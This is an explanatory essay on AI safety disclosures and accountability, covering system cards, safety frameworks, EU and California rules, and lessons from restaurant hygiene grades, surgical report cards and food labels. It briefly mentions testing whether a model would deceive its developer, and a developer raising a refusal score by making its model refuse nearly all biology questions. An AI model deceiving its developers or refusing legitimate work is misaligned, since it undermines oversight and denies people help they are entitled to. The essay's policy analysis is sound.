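# When AI safety disclosures lead to accountability

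## What AI safety disclosures and accountability are

AI safety disclosures are documents in which AI developers tell people outside the company about a system's risks, the tests they ran on it and the safeguards they built around it. Companies first published them by choice, but the European Union and three US states now require some of them. A disclosure can still give outsiders too little to act on. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, hardware or training method, or how it had built the training data. The US telecommunications agency NTIA listed these omissions in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). A reader who suspected a fault in the training data had almost no information to check. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had more information in February 2026, when it compared OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with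 OpenAI's own published safety policy and publicly alleged that the release broke California law.

### The documents

Most of what developers disclose comes in five kinds of document, and these overlap, since a developer will often fold one into another.

Developers publish a system card, or model card, with a new model. In it, their own staff describe what the model can do, how they tested it, where it fails and what safeguards apply to it. Originally, a model card covered one trained model, while a system card covered a whole product, in which several models may work together. NTIA still makes this distinction, but developers of large language models now use the names loosely.

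An evaluation result is the outcome of a test, such as the share of hacking exercises a model completed or the share of dangerous requests it refused. Most results reach the public in a system card, so the developer usually chose the test, ran it and wrote up the score. Sometimes an outside evaluator runs the test instead and publishes its own account.

A safety framework is a standing policy that a developer writes for all its advanced models and revises from time to time. Its core is a set of conditional promises that if a model reaches a certain level of capability, the company will put certain safeguards in place before going further. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has drafted a template with chapters on risk tiers, safety and security measures, evaluation standards, monitoring after release and the assignment of responsibility inside the company. A framework contains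 little information about any particular model, but outsiders can use it to judge what the company does later.

In a risk report, a developer uses test results, safeguards and past incidents to argue for a conclusion about how much danger its models pose. Some of these reports are published, while others go only to governments. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer sends a "Safety and Security Model Report" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models, before putting a model on the market. The report covers the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced its risks.

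Developers write incident reports after something goes wrong. Under the EU code, these reports should cover the timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates follow every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days after the matter is resolved, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. These reports go to authorities, and developers that also publish an account of an incident usually do so by choice.

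Whether a developer must produce any of this depends on where it operates and how large it is. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives a company a presumption of compliance, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance some other way. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a transparency report with each new model (a system card can serve) and report critical incidents to a state office, according to the statute's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares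 with California's. On 18 November 2026 California recommended further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

### From model card to system card

The system card developed from the model card, a record of one to two pages that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed for every released model in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They were responding to commercial systems, including face recognition, whose errors had been discovered only after people were using them. Their card had nine sections, from intended use and evaluation data to ethical considerations. Most importantly, it broke test results down by group, so that a high average could not hide a high error rate for, say, darker-skinned women. They hoped that people harmed by a model might use the card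 "to pursue remedies". They also conceded that developers might be unable to describe their training data, and companies took advantage of this. The format spread widely, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyses some 32,000 cards. But longer reports did not always disclose more. The 2023 reports for GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 both cite the model card proposal, and such reports can exceed 50 pages of dense technical prose, as Winecoff and Bogen (2024) observe in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*. Yet Meta, which had listed the sources of the first LLaMA's training data by percentage, described Llama 2's only as a "new mix of data from publicly available sources", as NTIA found. By May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 ran to about 120 pages. Much of it dealt with subjects that the original nine sections did not cover, such as whether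 the model could help someone build a biological weapon or would deceive its developer. In 2026 the system card also gained a legal function, because a Californian developer can use it to meet its statutory duty.

### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, who was writing about the institutions of the European Union, complained that the word "accountability" had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and wanted a definition narrow enough to check whether a given body was accountable.

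This definition also applies to companies, since it doesn't require the actor to be a public body. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add a particular safeguard before releasing any model that can carry out cyberattacks unaided, then releases a strong hacking model without it. The developer is the actor and a regulator is the forum. A statute obliges the company to explain and justify its decision to the regulator, perhaps by arguing that the model fell just short of the threshold. The regulator asks for the test records behind that argument, questions the people who ran the tests, and decides whether the company kept its promise. If the company broke it, a fine may follow. Without the power to ask for records, the regulator would have only what the company chose to submit. If no penalty were possible, the company would owe only answerability, a duty to explain and justify its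 conduct.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same structure in the Magna Carta of 1215. Under Clause 61, the barons elected twenty-five from among themselves. Any four of these could bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, backed by the threat of armed force.

Scholars disagree about whether the threat of sanctions is essential to accountability. Some hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require that sanctions be possible, though the forum need not impose one. He prefers the milder word "consequences", because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be very effective in getting people redress. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, keep the requirement but broaden the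 term to include moral blame and the loss of business. On this wide reading, a sanction is any negative consequence that follows an unfavourable judgement, whether a fine, a lawsuit, a lost sale or a delayed release. The wide reading suits AI developers, who have so far had more to fear from publicity than from fines, but it sets a low bar, because a week of bad headlines and a court order both count as sanctions despite being very different.

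Accountability concerns past conduct, but much of its effect may come earlier, because actors who expect a hostile judgement change their behaviour to avoid it. Bovens describes school inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain who put their reports online. He found little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Similarly, an AI company could repair a safeguard because it will soon have to describe it. Outsiders would find this hard to observe, since no dispute follows the repair.

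### Who can hold a developer to account

Bovens sorts forums into political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones. Most have a counterpart for an AI developer, though their powers differ greatly.

| Forum | What it can demand | What it can do with a bad judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | The reports and records that a statute prescribes | Seek or impose fines; under some laws, restrict a product |
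| Courts | Evidence, once somebody has brought a case | Award damages; order a company to act or to stop |
| Legislatures | Testimony and documents | Criticise the company in public; change the law |
| Auditors and outside evaluators | The access that a contract or a law gives them | Report a failing to the company, a regulator or the public |
| Customers and investors | Whatever their contracts or bargaining power will get them | Take their money elsewhere |
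| Journalists, watchdogs and researchers | Nothing by right | Publicise a failing; file a complaint with a regulator |
| Citizens | Nothing by right, beyond what the company must publish | Vote for legislators who will act; stop using the product |

Regulators have the most direct power, but the size of the penalties they can impose varies. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A company counts as a large developer there only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a single violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

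Courts apply the clearest standards because judges work from statute and precedent, but they act only when someone sues. Professional bodies provide almost no accountability in AI. A disciplinary tribunal can bar a doctor from practising, but no comparable body oversees AI engineers.

Auditors are a forum that is still being set up. Two California laws from September 2026 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to follow rules on independence and, from 2029, to register with the state. The laws do not require developers to commission audits (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*), although an audit may reduce a company's legal liability.

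The forum that judges an organisation often cannot punish it. Bovens observed this of audit offices, which expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister. Watchdogs and journalists are in the same position with AI companies. They act as intermediaries, who turn a disclosure into something others can use, and their influence depends on whether a regulator, customer or legislator acts on what they find. Forums also apply different tests, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A regulator asks whether the company obeyed the law, while a corporate customer may care mainly whether the product is reliable, so the same system card can satisfy one and alarm the other. Bovens also describes a problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that outsiders struggle to say who was responsible. Courts and regulators commonly avoid this problem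 by holding the organisation itself to account.

### Transparency, accountability and trust

Transparency is the availability of information to people outside the company. Bovens treats it as necessary for accountability but not enough on its own, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular forum examining it. Good record-keeping does not guarantee transparency either. Winecoff and Bogen note that a company may document a system completely and release none of the documentation, or release a document that leaves out the most relevant details.

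Accountability can also exist where the public sees very little. Loi and Spielkamp distinguish direct accountability, through information that anyone can read, from indirect accountability, through auditors who examine an organisation on the public's behalf. California's incident reports work indirectly. A state office reads them, but the statute exempts them from the public records law, so citizens have to rely on the office to ask the right questions.

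Trust is the audience's expectation that the developer will behave well when nobody is checking. A polished document can raise trust without revealing much, and a frank one may rightly lower it if what the company admits is alarming. Winecoff and Bogen therefore describe transparency as a way of calibrating trust rather than increasing it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's law as a mixture of trust and checking. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

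Whether a disclosure can support accountability depends on three conditions. The information must add usable knowledge, meaning that it lets a reader reach or change a judgement that matters to a decision. Some audience must have the skill, time, access and motive to interpret and check it. And that audience's conclusions must be able to lead to consequences for the developer.

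## What theories say disclosure needs before it produces accountability

The three conditions come from research on public disclosure, most of it about governments, banks and factories rather than AI. This research tried to explain why some disclosure rules changed how organisations behaved while others, with equally demanding written requirements, changed almost nothing. Political scientists have mostly attributed the failures to a lack of sanctions, while scholars of technology have more often attributed them to a lack of people reading the disclosures.

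### The action cycle

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe disclosure as an "action cycle" with six parts:

1. A government sets up a disclosure system.
2. Organisations release new information under it.
3. Users perceive the information and weigh it.
4. Users act on it.
5. The organisations notice what users did and weigh what it means for them.
6. The organisations respond.

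The users may be shoppers, investors, residents, campaign groups or regulators. Mortgage lending in the United States went through the whole cycle. A 1975 law, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires banks to publish their lending by race, gender, income and neighbourhood. Advocacy groups used the figures to build public cases against particular banks and negotiate with them. Regulators considered the figures when banks asked permission to merge. Researchers later found that banks tended to improve their lending before they applied for a merger, and that minority groups gained better access to mortgages in the 1990s. Few borrowers needed to read the figures, because organised groups and regulators used them, and a bank that wanted to merge could not ignore either.

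Fung and his co-authors' central claim is that information has to become part of the routines of both the people who use it and the organizations that disclose it. Users will factor it into their decisions only if they value it for a goal they already have, get it at the right time and place, and understand it. American employers have to label hazardous substances at work, but the labels have had little impact, partly because workers have few other jobs to go to and little power to change conditions. Home buyers may care a great deal about local schools, but estate agents' offices don't stock school report cards. Similarly, a system card published weeks after a model's release is too late for a corporate customer that has already signed a contract.

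The organisation must also be able to understand and respond to people's reactions to its disclosures. A carmaker may see sales of a rollover-prone model fall but still need three or four years to respond, because designing a car takes that long. A chemical company may notice bad publicity without realising that its neighbours are worried mainly about carcinogens.

Fung and colleagues say that a disclosure system has effects when it changes what people do, but is effective only when those changes significantly advance the policy's aim. American factories had to report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released, but not how poisonous the chemicals were or who was exposed to them. Journalists treated pounds as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters", which encouraged managers to reduce the pounds released rather than the risk. Total releases fell, but some factories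 may have switched to unlisted and more toxic substances, and others only changed how they estimated their releases. An AI developer whose critics looked at a single refusal rate would have a similar reason to improve that rate without reducing the underlying hazard.

The evidence for the theory is thinner than the number of policies studied suggests. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits Fung and his co-authors with analysing 18 policies. But their judgement about which policies work is based on only eight, according to *What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009).

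The eight cases were chosen because other researchers had already evaluated them. The 2004 paper adds that the systems it studied were mature and had strong public mandates, so a new rule with weak backing may do worse. The cycle was also derived from these cases, so they cannot be used to test it. The cycle is more useful for finding where a disclosure failed than for predicting whether one will work.

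The cycle also covers more than accountability. Accountability, as Bovens defines it, requires an actor to explain itself to a forum, but a customer who reads a bad report and leaves has cost the company business without asking for an explanation. Even when a regulator obtains a full explanation and imposes a fine, the company may not change what it does.

### Publicity and sanctions

*The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (Fox, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of transparency and two kinds of accountability. Opaque transparency is the release of information that doesn't reveal how an institution actually behaves, or that is unreliable or public only in name. Clear transparency gives outsiders reliable information about the institution's performance, responsibilities and spending. Soft accountability is answerability, and hard accountability adds the possibility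 of sanctions.

American farm subsidies show that clear transparency can fail to produce hard accountability. The data were officially public, but a watchdog had to invest heavily before other people could use them. Its work got impressive media coverage, but payments to large agribusinesses then went up. Fox observes that exposure works through shame, and that "the shameless may not be vulnerable to public exposure". He puts more faith in bodies that can investigate and produce new information than in those that can only pass on what an institution already holds. In *Rethinking 'What Counts' as Accountability* (2023), he was still looking for the missing links between transparency and accountability.

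Lindstedt and Naurin (2005), in *Transparency and Corruption*, a working paper that preceded their article *Transparency is not enough* (2010), put publicity between the two. Information is transparent if anyone who looks for it can get it. It has publicity only once a broad audience has taken it in. Accountability then requires that somebody make the wrongdoer pay. They model a corrupt official's choice as an inequality, in which the official takes the bribe if

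B > P × C

Here B is the benefit of the corrupt act, P is the probability that someone holds the official to account, and C is the penalty the official faces if that happens. Transparency can affect the official's choice only by raising P, and it does so only if the information reaches the public and some institution can impose the penalty.

The same arithmetic applies to a company. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by skipping a test it had promised to run, but would lose $40 million in fines and cancelled contracts if it were held to account. On average, it gains by skipping the test if the chance of being held to account is below 25%. A watchdog that raises that chance from 10% to 30% would therefore make skipping the test unprofitable. If the loss were only $1 million, the developer would profit from skipping the test even if it were certain to be held to account.

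Lindstedt and Naurin tested their argument on 107 countries, using press freedom as a proxy for transparency, free and fair elections for the public's ability to sanction officials, and education for its ability to take information in. Press freedom was associated with substantially less corruption in countries that had relatively free elections and high levels of education. Elsewhere the effect was minimal and statistically insignificant. Brunetti and Weder had earlier calculated that Norwegian levels of press freedom would bring Nigeria's corruption down to Belgium's level, a rise from 108th place to 26th in Lindstedt and Naurin's ranking. When Lindstedt and Naurin accounted for the quality of Nigeria's elections, the predicted rise was only to 81st, Albania's place, and the uncertainty was so large that Nigeria might not move at all.

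The corruption scores come from surveys of perceptions, and a free press both uncovers information and spreads it, so these data cannot cleanly separate the effect of transparency from that of publicity. Voters can also dismiss a minister, but not an AI company's chief executive. The finding that disclosure is worth much more where someone can act on it still carries over to AI. However, Schnell (2023), in *To Know Is To Act?*, draws on research from several disciplines and finds that citizens do react to information about corruption in countries with weak institutions. Disclosure is therefore not pointless where formal sanctions are weak, although a public reaction falls short of a penalty.

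### Readers who can understand and act

Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that an organisation can share all its documents, procedures and code without being transparent, if the relevant audience cannot understand them. They conclude that holding an algorithm accountable requires a critical audience, meaning people interested enough to examine it and able to question it. Good guidelines cannot replace such an audience. The British government reviewed the models behind its policies and called for proportionate quality checks, but Kemper and Kolkman point out that similar guidance had existed since at least 1990 and had not prevented serious modelling errors.

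Expert readers face limits too. A system can learn to make discriminatory decisions that a reviewer would not find in its code. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* argues that an outsider who obtained Facebook's News Feed algorithm would know nothing without the data, and that handing over the data would violate users' privacy. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) sets out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, and criticises the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it. For AI safety, the gap between knowing and governing may matter most, because a researcher could understand exactly why a safeguard fails and still have no way to make the developer fix it.

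However, a critical audience can grow over time. Congress gave the US financial regulator power over accounting standards in 1934, but until 1963 companies did not have to say which accounting methods they used. Pension funds later put billions of dollars into shares and scrutinised companies more closely, and advisers and commentators made a living explaining the accounts. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (2009), another chapter of *Full Disclosure*, describes this history as unusual. Disclosure rules often follow a crisis and tend to weaken once public attention moves on, because their costs fall on a few companies with strong reasons to lobby, while their benefits are spread thinly over many people. Reporting on workplace hazards and union finances, for example, has improved little since it began. Rules last better where users organise or where some of the companies benefit from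 disclosing.

### Three gaps in AI disclosure rules

Shen and colleagues apply this literature to rules that make AI developers describe their training data, chiefly California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act. They find three gaps between the rules and their aims.

The specification gap is the gap between a rule's goal and the information the rule requires. Suppose a woman wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her personal data. AB 2013 requires the developer to say whether its datasets include personal information, but not whether they include hers. To find out, she would need to query the training data, and Shen and colleagues find that no current policy gives her that access.

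The enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what companies do. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, so California's attorney general would probably have to sue under a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A full and honest disclosure could help someone bring a much more expensive copyright or privacy case, so a developer may rationally prefer to break the disclosure rule. Outsiders would struggle to detect the violation, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it. The action cycle offers little help with this problem, because Fung and his colleagues assume the information is accurate when they treat embeddedness as the most important condition.

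An accurate disclosure can fail to improve a company's conduct, a problem called the impact gap. Readers may not understand the information. If they do, they may have no alternative to switch to, since most developers train on as much of the internet as they can. A company may also comply by publishing a list of thousands of data sources in no useful order.

Only some of these difficulties apply to safety disclosures. An outside evaluator with access to a model can repeat some of the developer's tests, but no one can check a description of training data nearly as well. Claims about internal security or unreleased models are also much harder to verify from outside.

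### How likely steps can make an unlikely outcome

There are five links between the six parts of the action cycle. As an illustration, suppose each link holds with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If accountability depends on five steps and each has a 0.8 probability of success, a disclosure will fail about two times in three. Now suppose that readers have almost no way to act on what they learn, so the probability for that step is only 0.1. The overall chance of success falls to 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 4%. Perfecting one of the other steps would raise it only to about 5%, while doubling the weak one to 0.2 would raise it to about 8%. Legislators who keep adding to the required contents of a report may therefore gain very little if nobody can act on it.

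The links often succeed or fail together, but the calculation treats them as independent. After a scandal, journalists read more closely, customers ask more questions and regulators move faster. Suppose half of all disclosures get this kind of attention and have a 95% chance of success at each link, while the other half get little attention and have a 65% chance. The average for each link is still 80%, but the chance that every link succeeds is 77% for the first half and 12% for the second. That averages to about 44%, compared with 33% if the links were independent.

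Dependence can also work against disclosure, because a heavier penalty for an admitted failing strengthens the consequences but gives the developer more reason to write vaguely, as in the copyright example. The single-chain model also leaves out alternative routes. A system card may reach a regulator and a corporate customer separately, and if each route independently had a 33% chance of working, there would be a 55% chance that at least one did. In practice, both readers depend on the same document, so both routes fail if it omits the crucial fact.

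### The case against mandated disclosure

According to Shen and colleagues' summary, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that most people find the large volume of mandated information neither comprehensible nor useful. Federal home loans in the United States come with 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending. Adding more information can make this worse, because each extra page makes readers less likely to find the one that matters.

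This is a serious objection to any policy that relies on ordinary consumers, because few chatbot users will read a 120-page system card. It is much weaker when someone else reads the disclosures for them. Securities analysts turn company accounts into advice, and environmental groups have ranked factories by their emissions and let residents search the data by postcode. Shen and colleagues therefore want AI disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain the disclosures to others.

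But intermediaries need money and expertise, and their interests may differ from the public's. Fung and his co-authors note that a local environmental group may exaggerate a threat to attract members. The journalists who confused pounds of chemicals with danger were also intermediaries, as was the watchdog that publicised farm subsidies and then saw payments to agribusiness rise. So although intermediaries do read disclosures, this doesn't establish that consequences will follow.

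Another defence of mandated disclosure is that having to write a disclosure may change the writer's conduct before anyone reads it. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. Companies also tightened their governance before the rules that followed the Enron scandal took effect in 2003 and 2004. Fung and his co-authors compare this to deterrence, suggesting that managers try to predict how customers, employees or investors will react. Disclosure may also strengthen people inside the company, such as a safety officer who has argued for a change without success and can win support by pointing to the coming publication.

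The evidence for this effect is suggestive rather than strong. Promises to cut pollution don't show that companies cut it, and some of the later reductions existed only on paper. The Enron scandal gave companies a reason to improve their governance even without new rules. Deterrence also depends on developers expecting someone to read their reports critically, and a developer that publishes several reports without receiving a hard question may stop expecting one. The safety officer's advantage would probably fade for the same reason. A change of conduct before publication also isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, because no forum has yet asked for an explanation or passed judgement.

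### Three questions for every case

The theories suggest three questions to put to any disclosure, whether it concerns a restaurant kitchen or an AI model.

1. **What could a reader learn from it that would change a decision, and could anyone outside the organisation check it?** A good answer names a particular judgement, such as whether a developer kept a promise about safeguards.
2. **Who read it, and could they find a fault in it?** Publication alone is no evidence that such a reader exists.
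3. **What could that reader cause to happen, and what did the organisation do as a result?** If the organisation changed its conduct before publication, the answer should identify whose reaction it expected and what it feared they would do.

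## Restaurant hygiene grades, hospital report cards and food labels

Proposals for short safety labels on AI systems often take restaurant hygiene grades, or the nutrition panel on food packets, as their model. The evidence that the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows made anyone safer is much weaker than their reputation suggests, even though the grades seem to do well on all three questions. A diner can read one in a second and eat elsewhere, and a county inspector has checked the kitchen.

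### The Los Angeles grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously for hygiene grade cards, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. County inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but the county had not required restaurants to show customers the results.

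Inspectors start from 100 and deduct a fixed number of points for each violation: five for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches, two for a working but dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. For scores below 70, the card shows the number instead of a letter. The county closes a restaurant that scores below 60 twice in a row or has a severe problem such as an infestation. Every restaurant received a card at its next inspection, but each of the county's 88 incorporated cities decided for itself whether restaurants had to display it.

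*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined the county's inspection records from 1996 to 1998, the restaurants' quarterly revenue from tax data, and California hospital admissions for digestive illness from 1995 to 1999. Its main sample covered 13,544 restaurants, 57% of those in the county.

They first compared each restaurant's scores before and after the cards, allowing for two changes in the scoring rules. Where display was mandatory, scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. This estimate is limited because every restaurant got a card once it was inspected, so there was no ungraded group inspected at the same time. The revenue estimate is stronger because inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for a visit could be used for comparison. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Under mandatory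 display, an A raised revenue by 5.7%, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. A B raised it by about 0.7%, and a C lowered it by about 1%.

Scores could have risen because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors were more lenient. After the grade cards were introduced, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation to lift restaurants that had just missed an A. So they looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which inspectors could not influence. These had fallen by about 20%, relative both to the rest of California and to other digestive illnesses. Violations involving the building itself, such as poor ventilation, had also fallen by the equivalent of 19%. Inspectors would find these harder to ignore because a colleague might notice them on the next visit.

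The study became famous for its hospital finding. In a follow-up with public health specialists, *Impact of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards on Foodborne-Disease Hospitalizations in Los Angeles County* (2005), Simon, Leslie and colleagues estimated the fall in hospitalizations at 13.1% and found that it lasted for two more years. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, adopted restaurant grading after the 2003 study. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil used restaurant grading as their model of good disclosure, relying only on the Los Angeles evidence.

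### The salmonella outbreak

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the hospital finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* after planning a randomised trial of grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. Their calculations suggested that they would struggle to detect even a 20% fall in admissions, because the numbers vary so much from year to year. To understand why Los Angeles had produced such a clear result, they extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and collected reports of salmonella cases back to 1964.

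The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It hit the south of the state and peaked around 1994, and its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules. Cases then fell steeply across Southern California, and the outbreak ended at almost exactly the time the new grades began. Jin and Leslie's data started in 1995, after the peak, and they compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state, including northern counties that had no outbreak.

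Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants at all. These are the reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in the two counties:

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the year the grades began, the rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in Orange County.

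Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They repeated the original analysis as though the other Southern Californian counties had introduced grades in 1998, although none had changed its policy. Using data slightly different from the original, they estimated falls in admissions of roughly 24% to 27% for both Los Angeles and the other counties.

They found a second fault in the equation itself. The study's logic calls for a difference between two differences:

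effect = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − the same change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − the same change elsewhere)

The second bracket removes anything that affected digestive admissions generally. But Jin and Leslie's equation gave the comparison area a single trend for both kinds of illness, although food-related admissions were falling and the others were rising. Ho and colleagues showed how much this matters when Southern California is the comparison area. Measured in logarithms, which are close to percentages for small changes, food-related admissions fell by 0.19 in both places. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The full calculation gives almost no effect:

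(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

The original equation replaces both of the comparison area's trends with their average, −0.05. It also fits Los Angeles slightly differently, so the result becomes:

(−0.20 − (−0.05)) − (0.09 − (−0.05)) = −0.29

That is an apparent fall of about a quarter, and the averaging created nearly all of it.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied, in a paper of the same title, that the decline still holds when Los Angeles is compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it is not statistically significant when the comparison is with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades' effect might have spread beyond the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) gave good reasons to doubt this in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles. Los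 Angeles had over 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors visited each only once or twice a year, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread slowly. But the original method shows an effect of the same size across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998. Jin and Leslie also conceded that results from the corrected equation were more trustworthy.

None of this proves that the grades failed to prevent illness. In the abstract of an earlier version, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. Jin and Leslie counted between 309 and 431 food-related hospital admissions a year in Los Angeles, so a fall of 20% would mean some 60 to 85 fewer patients. A single outbreak linked to one poultry company in 2014 put about 186 Californians in hospital. According to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants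 helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), a later study compared salmonella infections in the city with those in the rest of the state and found that grading helped reduce them. But that study also compares one place with its surroundings, so a local outbreak or a change in the food supply could distort its results in the same way. An AI label would be even harder to evaluate by its results, because there are only a few frontier developers and the worst harms are rare.

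### What is left of the success story

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners used the grades and that restaurants had money at stake. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp in San Francisco, supports this. It reports that showing hygiene scores on the site cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. The worst scores had more effect when the site added a prominent warning, which cut intentions to buy by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to earn a second.

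The claim that kitchens became cleaner is more doubtful. Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital data to rule out lenient inspectors, and without those data their main remaining evidence is the fall in building violations, which the same inspectors recorded. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors scored too inconsistently for its grades to be reliable. He also found that grading distorted the use of enforcement resources. The Transparency Policy Project notes that his research found grade inflation in San Diego. Inspectors who know that one point will cost a restaurant thousands of dollars have a reason to be generous that they did not have when scores were unpublished.

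The Los Angeles grades therefore had consequences for restaurants, but nobody has shown convincingly that they protected diners. Politicians have mostly cited the grades as evidence that grading does protect diners. In 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified, officials and commentators had cited the hospital result.

### How a published death rate can change who gets surgery

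Cardiac surgery report cards show how many patients die after heart operations, so that patients and their doctors can choose a safer hospital. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) concluded that such cards had reduced social welfare because of how hospitals selected patients.

Suppose, for example, that a hospital operates on 100 patients with moderate heart disease and ten who are extremely ill. Two patients in each group die, so its death rate is 4 in 110, or 3.6%. If it stops accepting the ten sickest patients, its published rate drops to 2%. But if four of those ten die without surgery, total deaths among the 110 patients rise from four to six.

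Publishers can adjust the rates for how ill each hospital's patients were. This helps, but a surgeon examining a patient may notice signs of danger that the adjustment leaves out, and can still avoid patients who are sicker than their records suggest.

Restaurant grades largely avoid this problem because inspectors score the kitchen, not its customers' health, so a restaurant can't improve its grade by turning away people who get sick easily. A single refusal rate for AI models has the same fault as the surgical report cards. A developer could raise it by making its model refuse nearly all biology questions, and vaccine researchers with legitimate questions would lose a useful tool. A second score for how often the model refuses harmless requests would make this easier to detect.

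Patients may also respond less to ratings than diners do. Ho and colleagues cite a 2012 study of American nursing homes in which Werner and co-authors found that report cards steered people towards better-rated homes, but called the effect "minimal".

### Nutrition labels and the missing checks

American food companies write their own nutrition labels. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees the labelling rules for about 80% of foods. *Food Labeling* (2008), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the FDA had "little assurance" that companies complied.

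FDA guidance told investigators to review at least three product labels at every food safety inspection, but the agency had no reliable data on how many they reviewed. Between 2001 and 2007, the number of domestic food firms under its authority grew from about 51,000 to more than 65,000, while the number inspected fell slightly, from 14,721 to 14,566. The share inspected in a year fell from about 29% to 22%. In 2007 the FDA inspected only 96 foreign firms, although the United States imported food from tens of thousands of them in more than 150 countries. The agency also tested the accuracy of labels on a limited number of foods in the laboratory and found high error rates for certain nutrients.

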